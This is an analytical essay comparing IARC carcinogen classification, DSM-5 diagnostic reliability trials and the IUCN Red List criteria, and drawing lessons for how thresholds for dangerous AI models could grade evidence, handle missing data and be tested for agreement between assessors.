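Agents are often placed in Group 3 because nobody has done the research, so the classification does not mean that an agent is safe. If good studies suggest that an agent is harmless, the working group still places it in Group 3, but may add a sentence describing it as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. The group number alone doesn't distinguish such an agent from one that scientists have barely examined.

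### Bacon and beef

The 2015 evaluation of meat used an earlier version of the rules, but its results fit the 2019 table. Many studies had compared cancer rates among people who ate different amounts of meat. For processed meat, the working group found sufficient evidence that it causes colorectal cancer. That finding puts processed meat in the first row of the table, where the animal and mechanistic grades make no difference. The group also found a link with stomach cancer, but the evidence was too weak for a firm conclusion.

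Several studies also found more colorectal cancer among people who ate more red meat, such as beef, pork and lamb. Kurt Straif, then head of the Monographs programme, said in an interview with IARC (2015) that this evidence was not as strong as for processed meat. The group graded it as limited. But WHO also reported strong mechanistic evidence of how red meat could cause cancer, and the two findings together put it in Group 2A.

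A substance in a lower group may still cause more deaths than one in a higher group. The experts were less sure that red meat causes cancer than that processed meat does, but the Global Burden of Disease Project estimated that diets high in red meat could be responsible for 50,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide if the link is causal, compared with 34,000 for processed meat.

IARC also estimated the size of the risk. In an announcement reproduced by the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), it said that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18 per cent. This is a relative increase. If 50 out of 1,000 people who eat no processed meat would develop the disease at some point, the number would rise to 59 if all 1,000 ate 50 grams a day. Straif said in the same announcement that the risk to an individual "remains small", but that it matters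 for public health because so many people eat processed meat.

Many people misunderstood the figure. English and Slevin (2015) wrote within days, in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*, that this way of presenting the risk had caused confusion and some hostile reactions. In the example above, the real increase is nine people in 1,000, so someone who reads "18 per cent" as the chance of getting cancer from a daily portion will overestimate the danger twentyfold. The working group did not need the figure to classify processed meat, but many people heard about the figure and the classification at the same time.

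### Do working groups condemn too much?

Some critics have accused IARC of being biased towards calling things carcinogenic. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, answered them partly by counting the classifications from the programme's first four decades. The table compares their figures with IARC's own from mid-2026.

| Group | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic | 114 (12%) | 135 (13%) |
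| 2A, probably carcinogenic | 69 (7%) | 98 (9%) |
| 2B, possibly carcinogenic | 283 (29%) | 329 (31%) |
| 3, not classifiable | 504 (52%) | 498 (47%) |
| 4, probably not carcinogenic | 1 (under 1%) | No longer in use |

IARC generally reviews an agent only if someone already suspects it of causing cancer. Even so, by 2015 it had classified fewer than one in five of the agents it reviewed as carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic to humans, its top two groups. Pearce and colleagues argued that this does not fit a process heavily biased towards finding carcinogens. They are right to reject the crudest version of the charge, that working groups condemn nearly everything they review.

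The count can't rule out a milder bias. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the agents really cause cancer. Classifying 19 per cent as carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic would be far too many if the true share were 5 per cent, and far too few if it were 40 per cent. Many agents are also in Group 3 because of missing data. A working group with no useful studies has to put an agent there however suspicious its members are, so a biased group and an unbiased one would classify it the same way. A better test would look only at agents with plenty of evidence and compare IARC's conclusions with those of later, larger studies.

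Since 2015, the total number of classified agents has grown by about 90 while Group 3 has shrunk slightly, so all the growth has been in the groups that imply some suspicion. Working groups may have become more willing to place agents in those groups. But IARC considers whether enough studies exist when it chooses agents, and it re-evaluates old ones when new evidence appears, so the same pattern could arise without any change in standards.

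Pearce and colleagues also wrote that no working group had ever reversed an earlier Group 1 classification, though the papillomavirus is an exception. The paper had more than one hundred authors, many of whom had served on working groups, so they were partly defending their own work.

### Mustard gas and processed meat

Boobis and colleagues object to classifying hazards without regard to potency. Group 1 includes both processed meat and sulfur mustard (mustard gas). Within a single category, they write, the dose needed to cause cancer can vary by a factor of ten million. Someone who knows only that a substance is in Group 1 can't tell whether to avoid it completely or eat it occasionally.

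In their view, such categories date from a time when scientists expected to find fairly few carcinogens and get rid of them. Researchers then began giving rats and mice the highest doses the animals could tolerate, and about half the chemicals they tested, including natural ones, caused tumours. Some of these chemicals cause cancer only because large doses damage tissue, which then has to keep repairing itself. Below a certain dose, they may pose no cancer risk.

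Boobis and colleagues say that the public and governments often react to the category alone, which leads to health scares and the loss of useful products. Their best example is a 2009 EU law that bars pesticides in the two highest categories of the EU's own carcinogen scheme, which uses IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence. The maker has to submit a full risk assessment, but a product can be barred because of its category alone.

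One of the ten authors worked for Syngenta, a pesticide company with an obvious interest in that law. Six were consultants or had their own firms, and three worked at universities. Four of the consultants had retired from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and two of the ten had served IARC. The authors declared no specific funding for the paper. These ties are a good reason to check the paper's claims, but its main claim, that Group 1 includes agents of very different potency, is true, and IARC says much the same.

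The paper's argument about animal tests is less convincing as a criticism of Group 1, because most agents are placed there on the basis of studies in humans. This includes processed meat, the paper's main example. Those studies found more cancer in people who ate ordinary amounts of ham and sausages, not in rats given enormous doses. The argument has more force against Group 2B, where animal evidence alone can be enough.

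Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC made a similar point in a 2017 reply to their critics. Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* reports that they said the critics had largely left out human studies and had confused the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political process of managing risks. They called the demand for a full risk assessment before any action "a political stance, not a scientific one". The same article reports that the campaign group ChemSec added that the outcome of a risk assessment can depend on the data used, and that calls for more data can be a way to postpone a decision.

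Boobis and colleagues answered that IARC's approach had encouraged governments to go straight from identifying a hazard to restricting it. They accepted that IARC might be useful for poorly tested chemicals and for lifestyle factors, but did not want it to evaluate chemicals that need regulatory approval and already have plenty of data. They did not say who should decide when a chemical has enough data.

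IARC has the stronger argument about who is responsible for the pesticide law, because European legislators wrote it and could have made the ban depend on a risk assessment. But IARC has known for years that people misread its groups as a ranking of danger, despite the explanation in its preamble. Publishing a rough indication of potency next to the group, where the data allow, would help.

In 2022 the same ten critics, Doe and colleagues, proposed a replacement. They rate a chemical's potency as high if it has an effect at doses below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, and low if it has an effect only at doses above 100 milligrams. They then ask whether the chemical causes mutations directly, speeds up cancer in some other specific way, or does so only by damaging tissue. Potency and mechanism together determine the chemical's category, from A, for the strictest controls, to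 C. IARC puts both benz[a]anthracene, a potent chemical that damages DNA, and inhaled titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in Group 2B, but the proposed scheme puts the first in A and the second in C.

This scheme is more useful than IARC's groups for deciding how strictly to control a chemical, but it hides how certain the experts are. For example, scientists disagree about whether ochratoxin A, a kidney poison, damages DNA. TheScheme's example puts it in B on the assumption that it does not, but if it does, it belongs in A. The examples are only illustrations, but a regulator who used the scheme would face the same choice, and the letter would not show the doubt. A good label would include both the strength of the evidence and potency, which IARC's groups leave out.

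### What AI could take from the table

AI companies' thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, describe how much harm a model could do but don't grade the strength of the evidence, whereas IARC's groups grade the evidence but not the amount of harm. One company might run a large trial with novices and another a quick multiple-choice test, and both could announce that their models were below the threshold.

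Named streams of evidence would make that difference visible. For biological weapons, the streams might be trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help, tests of the model on its own, and records of real misuse. Assessors would grade each stream separately and publish the grades. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, in which participants only drafted plans, might count as limited evidence in the first stream. Outsiders could then dispute that grade instead of the company's overall verdict. If assessors also had to decide in advance how the grades combine, they would find it harder to play down an inconvenient result.

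A category for "not enough evidence" would help too. Most current arrangements class a model only as above a threshold or not, so a model nobody has tested properly can look the same as one that has been through months of demanding tests. Anthropic came close to using such a category when it treated Opus 4 cautiously.

A category like IARC's Group 3 could work for AI only if it came with a duty, such as further tests before release or stricter safeguards in the meantime. Nobody has to do anything in particular when IARC puts a chemical in Group 3, and the chemical can stay there for decades. An AI developer does much of the testing of its own model, so it could keep the model in such a category by testing it badly.

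## Do psychiatrists applying the same manual reach the same diagnosis?

IARC classifies an agent once and publishes the result, but clinicians apply the DSM's categories to each patient, so two of them can apply the same criteria to the same patient and disagree. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of the manual (DSM-5) in 2013, it tested how often that happens. Clinicians agreed well on post-traumatic stress disorder and badly on major depression, one of the most common diagnoses they make.

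### Five symptoms out of nine

Major depression shows how a typical DSM category works. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) gives nine symptoms:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowness that other people can see
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
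- trouble concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

The patient must have at least five of these symptoms during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must be a change from how the person was before. They must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important area. The clinician has to rule out drugs and physical illness as the cause, and check that a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia does not explain the symptoms better. A past manic episode (a spell of abnormally high mood and energy) also excludes the diagnosis, because it suggests bipolar disorder.

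Patients with very different symptoms can meet this rule. In total, 227 combinations of the nine symptoms satisfy it, and two patients can qualify while sharing only one symptom. For example, one might be sad, sleepless, restless, tired and losing weight. The other might also be tired, but have lost interest in everything, feel guilty, struggle to concentrate and think about death.

The manual requires at least five symptoms for a diagnosis of depression, but the clinician has to judge whether each one is present. No instrument measures "markedly diminished" interest or "clinically significant" distress, and two clinicians can disagree about whether a patient's tiredness counts as the fifth symptom. After a bereavement, the clinician must also decide whether someone has depression on top of ordinary grief, taking into account the person's history and how people in their culture express loss.

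### Why DSM-III turned to checklists

The first two editions of the manual, from 1952 and 1968, relied heavily on psychoanalytic ideas about what causes mental illness. The weakness of this approach became obvious around 1970, when researchers investigated why hospitals in New York and London reported such different rates of schizophrenia. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes how the team used standard interviews, videotapes and case records, and found that the gap came largely from how doctors diagnosed patients. Many patients diagnosed with schizophrenia in New York would have been diagnosed with manic depression in London.

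Psychiatry was also under attack from outside. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* reports that critics such as Thomas Szasz denied that all psychiatric conditions were true illnesses, and that the US government and insurers cut funding in the 1970s, partly because psychiatrists had no uniform way of classifying patients.

A group at Washington University in St Louis, led by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, had meanwhile written explicit criteria for about a dozen disorders. Robert Spitzer, who headed the work on the third edition (DSM-III), extended their method to the whole manual in 1980. The new criteria mostly avoided theories about causes, so a psychoanalyst and a brain researcher could both use them. But DSM-III had 265 diagnoses, and Surís and colleagues point out that nobody has tested most of the manual's disorders as thoroughly as the original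 dozen or so.

### Who writes the criteria and who approves them

The American Psychiatric Association appointed a task force for DSM-5 that included the chairs of 13 work groups, each responsible for a family of disorders. The work groups reviewed research and drafted criteria, and the public sent in about 25,000 comments. According to the Association, separate committees then reviewed the scientific evidence and the likely effects on clinical practice and public health, and another group looked at legal consequences. The drafts went next to the Association's Assembly and then to its Board of Trustees, which approved them in December 2012. The Association also considers proposals for individual changes between editions. A steering committee assesses the evidence for each proposal, and the Board must approve any change.

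An IARC working group has the final say on its classification, whereas DSM work groups only propose changes. The extra reviews are a useful check on specialists who have grown attached to a disorder they study. But the trustees who make the final decision also run a professional society that sells the manual and whose members treat the patients diagnosed with it. Critics have also objected to panel members' financial ties to drug companies.

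A diagnosis can affect jobs and court cases, and it often decides who gets care. Most mental health facilities require one before they admit or treat someone, according to *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL into an in-patient adolescent clinical setting*, though it can also make health insurance harder to get. The Association's leaders acknowledged that narrower criteria may cause some patients to lose services, and that wider criteria may enlarge the market for drugs. If clinicians would diagnose the same patient differently, some of these consequences depend on which clinician the patient happens to see.

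### Agreement and truth

Psychiatrists call a diagnosis reliable if different clinicians tend to give it to the same patients, and valid if it picks out a real and coherent condition. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) uses fever to show that a diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Clinicians can easily agree on who has a temperature, but a diagnosis of "fever" would lump together people with flu, malaria and appendicitis, who need different treatments. Psychiatrists could presumably also have agreed quite well on which patients were homosexual when the manual listed homosexuality as a disorder, but their agreement would not have made it an illness.

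Robins and Guze proposed checking a diagnosis's validity by describing the symptoms carefully, separating the disorder from similar disorders, looking for laboratory findings, following patients over time, and seeing whether the condition runs in families. The psychiatrists who wrote DSM-III knew that they lacked most of this evidence. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that they put reliability first and hoped validation would follow once researchers everywhere were studying patients who met the same definition. Validation mostly hasn't followed, and *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* calls the categories' failure to meet Robins and Guze's standards "the great shock of the past forty years".

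Reliability still matters, because a diagnosis can't be valid in practice without it. If clinicians disagree about who has a disorder, studies of its causes or treatment will mix people who have it with people who don't.

### How to calculate kappa

The percentage of cases on which two clinicians agree can be very misleading. Suppose each of them diagnoses a rare disorder in 5 per cent of patients, picked at random. They will agree about 90 per cent of the time, almost always because both said no. Kappa corrects for this:

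kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two clinicians separately assess the same 100 patients for a disorder. Both diagnose it in 10 patients, and neither diagnoses it in 70. They disagree on the other 20, with each clinician diagnosing the disorder in 10 of them.

| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
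| First clinician: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First clinician: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two psychiatrists agree on 80 of the 100 patients, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes to 20 per cent of patients. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and no in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

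The two clinicians agreed about 80 per cent of the patients overall, but the second agreed about only 10 of the 20 people the first had diagnosed.

Even specialists can find kappa unintuitive. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the American Journal of Psychiatry, gives the example of two colleagues who agree 85 per cent of the time on an illness that affects 10 per cent of patients, and puts their kappa at 0.46. If each colleague diagnoses the illness in a tenth of the patients, the formula above gives about 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 would require roughly 90 per cent agreement.

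### The DSM-5 field trials

The Association ran its trials at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, mostly in 2011. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that the trials involved 279 clinicians and enrolled 2,246 patients, of whom more than 86 per cent had two interviews. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, and a different clinician conducted each one without knowing any earlier diagnosis. This gap was long enough for the two judgments to be independent, but few patients would have recovered or fallen ill in that time.

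The clinicians had only the kind of training that any clinician could get once the manual was published. They interviewed patients in their usual way, then went through the criteria on a computerised checklist. The Association designed and analysed the trials centrally so that the work groups would not be assessing their own work.

Rare disorders were a problem because a reasonably precise kappa required 28 cases. If a disorder affects 5 per cent of a clinic's patients, researchers would need about 560 patients to find that many. The designers therefore included extra patients who seemed likely to have the rarer disorders, and corrected for this in the analysis. Even so, eight diagnoses had too few patients at every site.

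Regier and colleagues obtained usable estimates for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. They rated five "very good" (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79), nine "good" (0.40 to 0.59), six "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20). They did not test most of the manual's diagnoses. The table gives some of the results, for adults unless marked otherwise.

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range between sites | Rating |
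|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Good |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.76 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (children) | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.49 | Questionable |
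| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | About 0 | −0.04 to 0.19 | Unacceptable |

The Houston site tested both depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. If the first clinician diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, the chance that the second would do so too was about 82 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the first had not. For depression, the figures were 52 and 27 per cent, so a first diagnosis was only a weak guide to the second.

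Part of the disagreement probably arose because many patients had several problems at once. One clinician might record depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while a colleague might decide that post-traumatic stress disorder covered all the symptoms. They would agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three. The editorial also attributes disagreement to the broad criteria for depression, which cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

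Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder was a newly proposed diagnosis for people with some symptoms of both anxiety and depression but too few to be diagnosed with either. Its kappa of about zero means the first clinician's diagnosis did not help predict the second's.

The differences between sites are as worrying as the averages. Diagnoses of mild neurocognitive disorder (a modest decline in memory or thinking) were fairly consistent at the Mayo Clinic and almost arbitrary at the University of California, Los Angeles. The pooled kappa of 0.48 describes neither site. But the sites also treated different people, so *You Can’t Turn a Sow’s Ear Into a Silk Purse*, in Psychiatric Times, goes too far in calling such gaps proof that the Association ran the trials badly. The Los Angeles patients were on average about 25 years older than those at the Mayo Clinic. Agreement on disruptive mood dysregulation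 disorder, which involves severe and persistent irritability, was highest at the site with mainly hospital inpatients, who tend to be the clearest cases.

### Did the Association lower the bar?

The trials' chief methodologist, Helena Kraemer, and four colleagues wrote in January 2012 that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 was acceptable. The interviews were over, but the results were not yet public. Allen Frances, who had led the fourth edition (DSM-IV), replied within days in Psychiatric Times. In *Two Fallacies Invalidate the DSM-5 Field Trials* (2012), he accused them of preparing readers for bad news. He wrote that, by tradition, a kappa above 0.8 was good, one above 0.6 was fair and anything lower was poor.

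Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, made the complaint more carefully. The DSM-III trials had counted only kappas above 0.7 as good agreement, and had achieved 0.66 overall when two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. They argued from this that ordinary clinicians could reach at least 0.6, and that anything less was "a cause for concern". Kraemer's group had defended its standards by citing low kappas elsewhere in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues replied that in one of the cited studies, on skin infections in children, the researchers themselves had described a kappa of about 0.4 as poor.

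Frances overstated how settled the old standards were. Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012) cites a widely used 1977 scale on which a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". Still, the critics were right that psychiatry's own standard had dropped, because what the DSM-5 trials labelled "good" would have fallen well short of "good" in Spitzer's trials.

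It is harder to say whether diagnosis itself had become less reliable. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, and Kraemer argued in Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* that the DSM-IV trials had screened patients carefully and given clinicians special training, whereas the new trials took patients as they came. Their best evidence is depression, which they had included as a reference because its criteria had barely changed since DSM-IV. New wording therefore could not explain its low score.

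This reply works less well against Spitzer, because the DSM-III trials also used fairly ordinary patients and interviews. But the trials were small. Regier and colleagues note that many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and that the reports gave no margins of error. The overall figure of 0.66 also measured agreement on broad classes of disorder, which is easier to reach than agreement on a specific diagnosis such as major depression.

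Later evidence suggests that how clinicians gather information strongly affects whether they agree. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* reports that kappa for major depression can reach 0.75 or more with a semi-structured interview, which takes the clinician through the criteria systematically. Few clinicians use such interviews in routine practice.

Better interviews would not remove all the disagreement. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries written descriptions of patients, so that everyone had identical information. The doctors chose from 30 diagnoses in the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-10. Any two of them agreed about 55 per cent of the time, which is 0.48 on a scale that works like kappa. The doctors' experience made no significant difference to how often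 they agreed.

Nearly all the doctors recognised a clear case of bipolar disorder, but only 37 per cent diagnosed schizophrenia in a patient who had it along with prominent obsessions, while 41 per cent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. Nobody had told them to work through the criteria, so the study measures doctors' habits more than the quality of the classification, though those habits are arguably what matters to a patient.

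Frances also objected that the trials failed to measure how many more people the new criteria would label as ill. Kraemer responded that, where a comparison was possible, the new criteria typically produced slightly fewer diagnoses than the old. But the trials took place in clinics, among people who already had symptoms, so they could not show how many people outside clinics would newly qualify. Regier and colleagues accepted that studies of the general population would have to wait until the manual was finished, whereas a critic worried about false positives would want them done first.

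### What the Association changed

The Association dropped mixed anxiety-depressive disorder. Kupfer and Kraemer wrote that all the diagnoses with unacceptable reliability had been substantially revised or dropped from the proposals. The Association moved attenuated psychosis syndrome, a proposed diagnosis for people with mild psychotic symptoms, to a section for conditions that need further study. The trials had included too few patients with the syndrome to measure its reliability properly.

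Other weak results led to smaller changes. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder entered the manual even though its kappa was close to zero at two of three sites. For major depression, the Association added labels for patients who also have anxiety or some manic symptoms but did not change the core criteria, which were still the same in the 2022 edition.

Clarke and colleagues had said from the start that the trials alone would not decide which diagnoses went into the manual. That was reasonable, since millions of patients, their doctors and their insurers already relied on the diagnosis of major depression, and dropping it over a kappa of 0.28 would have been absurd. But this also shows that a poor result can do little to remove a category already in use. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder was much easier to drop because nobody's treatment depended on it yet.

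The Association was also short of time. According to the critic in Psychiatric Times, it had planned a second stage of testing but abandoned it. Scientific American's *Field Tests for Revised Psychiatric Guide Reveal Reliability Problems* noted that new trials would take years to arrange and run, so the Association could not repeat them without delaying publication.

### Testing thresholds before they count

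Anyone who writes criteria for dangerous AI systems should therefore test them with independent assessors before duties depend on them, and leave enough time to rewrite the ones that fail. Thresholds that rely on a word like OpenAI's "meaningful" need this testing most. A regulator could give the same evidence about a model to several teams that had no part in writing the threshold, have them work separately, and check whether they put the model in the same category.

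There are too few frontier models to estimate kappa precisely from real cases, but a regulator could use written cases, as Boberg and colleagues did. It could prepare files on invented models, each describing test results, safeguards and gaps in the evidence, and send them to many assessors. Most of the files should describe borderline models, since assessors will probably agree about a spam filter whatever the criteria are. The regulator should also announce beforehand how much agreement is enough, to prevent an argument like the one over DSM-5.

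Even if teams agreed on which models crossed a threshold, the threshold could be in the wrong place. For example, every team might agree that a model had passed a multiple-choice virology test, but passing might have little to do with whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

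## How do endangered species lists set thresholds, and who has the last word?

The Red List uses numbers where the DSM relies on judgment. A psychiatrist has to decide whether a patient's loss of interest is "marked", but if a species' population can be counted, assessors can check whether it has fewer than 250 adults able to breed. The numbers are still partly conventions, and governments rather than IUCN decide which species get legal protection. Some governments leave themselves much more freedom than others to ignore the scientists.

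### Five criteria

The Red List has three categories for threatened species: Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026) report in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* that by 2025 these categories held 48,646 species, about 28 per cent of the 172,620 that IUCN had assessed. Assessors test each species against five criteria, A to E. The thresholds below come from IUCN (2012), the current edition of the rules.

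| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: past decline that is reversible, with a cause that is understood and has ceased | 90% or more | 70% or more | 50% or more |
| A2 to A4: other past or future declines | 80% or more | 50% or more | 30% or more |
| B1: extent of occurrence | Under 100 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 20,000 km² |
| B2: area of occupancy | Under 10 km² | Under 500 km² | Under 2,000 km² |
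| C: small, declining population | Under 250 mature individuals | Under 2,500 | Under 10,000 |
| D: very small population | Under 50 mature individuals | Under 250 | Under 1,000 |
| E: calculated probability of extinction | 50% or more within 10 years or three generations | 20% or more within 20 years or five generations | 10% or more within 100 years |

A mature individual is one that can reproduce. The extent of occurrence is the area inside a line drawn around all the places the species lives, and the area of occupancy is the part of that area the species uses. For criterion A, assessors measure the decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A generation's length is the average age of the parents of newborns. A1 and A2 cover past declines, A3 covers future ones, and A4 covers declines over a period spanning past and future.

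Under Criterion B, a small range counts only if at least two of three conditions hold: the population is badly fragmented or lives in very few locations, it is continuing to decline, and it fluctuates wildly. Under Criterion C, a small population counts only if it is declining in one of several specified ways. For Endangered, a fall of 20 per cent within five years or two generations is enough. Criterion D doesn't require decline, because a very small population can die out by chance.

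A species has to meet only one criterion to be listed as threatened, and it takes the highest category that any criterion supports. IUCN (2024), in its guidelines for assessors, compares this to emergency doctors who focus on a patient's worst symptoms instead of averaging them with the healthy signs. Averaging would often be impossible, because assessors rarely have data for all five criteria. They use criterion B, which covers geographic range, most often because it needs maps rather than population counts.

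The rule leads to more listings than any single criterion would, because a species is more likely to meet at least one of four criteria than one particular criterion, even if all four imply the same risk. IUCN accepts this, and in return assessors miss fewer species. The EU's AI Act has no such rule for the seven criteria the Commission uses to designate models. If a model had alarming results on one criterion and ordinary results on the other six, the Commission could reasonably decide either way.

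### A worked example

Suppose a seabird species had 12,000 mature individuals three generations ago and has 5,400 now, a decline of 55 per cent.

If fishing nets are still drowning the birds, or nobody knows why they are disappearing, the assessor uses A2. A decline of 55 per cent falls between the thresholds for Endangered (50 per cent) and Critically Endangered (80 per cent), so the bird is Endangered.

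Now suppose the cause was a pesticide that farmers have stopped using, scientists understand how it harmed the birds, and the population can recover. The assessor then uses A1, which sets higher thresholds because the danger has passed. The same 55 per cent loss now leads to a lower category, Vulnerable, because Endangered requires 70 per cent.

The assessor must also check the other criteria. The bird has 5,400 mature individuals, which is below the limit of 10,000 for Vulnerable under criterion C but above the limit of 2,500 for Endangered. If the decline is continuing, the bird could qualify as Vulnerable at most under C. The population is too large for criterion D. Unless the bird has a very small range or a model predicts a high chance of extinction, its category depends on A2.

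IUCN makes the lower category hard to qualify for. The assessor must identify the threat and understand how it works and on what scale. If any of the three conditions fails for 10 per cent or more of the population, A2 applies instead. A similar rule would suit AI models that have behaved dangerously in testing. A developer could get a lower classification by showing that it understood the cause and had removed it, but not just by reporting that the behaviour had stopped.

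### Precautionary but realistic

Nobody has counted most species, so IUCN lets assessors rely on estimates, inferences and sometimes suspicions. Under its guidelines, if loggers have cleared 70 per cent of a forest species' range in five years, assessors might be justified in suspecting that its population has fallen by 50 per cent over ten years. That suspicion would be enough to list the species as Endangered under criterion A2. Criteria C and D are stricter and require at least an estimate of the number of mature individuals.

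When the data are uncertain, the assessor gives a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. If surveys put the seabird's current population between 4,800 and 6,600, it has declined by 45 to 60 per cent. Under A2 it could be Vulnerable or Endangered, and IUCN recommends the higher category in such cases. It tells assessors to be "precautionary but realistic", meaning they should neither wait for strong evidence of a threat nor assume the worst case.

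For this precautionary attitude, IUCN suggests a risk tolerance between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly below the middle of a scale where lower values are more precautionary. The formula F / (F + M) from the first section gives a rough idea of how mild this is, although the scale does not measure probability. In that formula, a threshold of 0.40 would mean that missing a threatened species is only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That seems low when extinction is permanent, though listing almost every species as threatened would not help anyone choose which to save.

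Assessors label a species "Data Deficient" if the data are so poor that any category is plausible. They must document why they chose this label, and IUCN discourages them from using it freely, partly because conservationists may overlook the species that have it. IUCN suggests that such a species may deserve as much attention as a threatened one until someone can assess it.

The Red List separates two cases that IARC's Group 3 combines. A well-studied species that seems safe is Least Concern, and one without enough data is Data Deficient. But IUCN can only recommend attention for Data Deficient species, and no government has to follow the recommendation.

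### Where the numbers come from

IUCN's categories were more subjective until 1994. In 1987, IUCN appointed Georgina Mace to lead work on a new system, and she and Russell Lande published the first proposal in 1991. Hundreds of specialists tested and revised it before IUCN adopted the criteria in 1994. A review led to further changes, published in 2001, and the thresholds have stayed the same since.

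IUCN acknowledges in its rules that "no formal justification for these values exists". It says the thresholds are subjective, because they divide a continuous risk into blocks, but not arbitrary. It defends them on practical grounds. The highest threshold in criterion A is 90 per cent because, with a higher one, a species might die out before anyone could list it as Critically Endangered. IUCN raised the lowest from 20 to 30 per cent to distinguish real declines from ordinary fluctuations. The others are spaced fairly evenly between them. IUCN also wanted each category to contain a useful number of species, rather than almost none or almost all.

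That is a good reason to use round numbers, but it doesn't justify any particular one. A fixed threshold still lets people compare a frog with an orchid, or this decade with the last, but it doesn't show how likely either species is to go extinct. Only Criterion E uses extinction probabilities, and IUCN warns readers not to apply them to species listed under the other four criteria.

Researchers can't check the criteria simply by waiting to see which species die out, because a listing may prompt people to save the species. Akçakaya and colleagues describe two other tests. In one study, assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using only data from before the extinction. They put the extinct species in high categories and the survivors in low ones. In other studies, researchers simulated populations and found that the criteria identified the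 species that would die out long before they did.

Most of the paper's 26 authors belong to the IUCN commission responsible for the criteria, so they are defending their own system. But they also report that, in the study of pairs, assessors varied a lot in how they interpreted the same evidence. The kind of disagreement that the DSM-5 trials found evidently persists under numerical thresholds, though some of it moves to the estimates that assessors compare with the thresholds.

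The method of measurement can matter as much as the threshold. If a plant grows in 60 scattered spots, each in a separate square of a map with two-kilometre squares, it occupies 60 × 4 = 240 km², which is below the limit for Endangered. With ten-kilometre squares, the same plant could occupy 60 × 100 = 6,000 km² and exceed even the limit for Vulnerable. IUCN therefore recommends two-kilometre squares for every species and considers it a mistake to apply its thresholds to areas measured in another way. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations needs the same care, because two companies that count operations differently could report different totals for the same training run.

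People also tend to treat approximate numbers as exact. Under part of criterion D, a species can be listed as Vulnerable if it lives in a very small area, "typically" under 20 km², where a plausible event could quickly bring it close to extinction. IUCN complains that assessors often read 20 km² as a strict limit and forget to ask whether such an event is likely.

### One set of thresholds for tuna and trees

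IUCN applies the same thresholds to every species except micro-organisms, and critics say this suits some groups badly. Its main adjustment is to measure declines over three generations, or ten years if that is longer. Suppose two species each lose 3 per cent of their population a year. One has a generation of three years, so the assessor looks back ten years and finds a decline of 1 − 0.97^10, or 26 per cent, which is too small for Vulnerable. The other has a generation of 20 years, so the assessor looks back 60 years and finds a decline of 1 − 0.97^60, or 84 per cent, which makes it Critically Endangered.

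The lists measure declines over longer periods for long-lived species because these species recover more slowly from the same losses. Akçakaya and colleagues use this argument against G. J. Edgar, who suggested measuring all declines over a fixed period. They say that this would underestimate the danger to long-lived species, and they are probably right.

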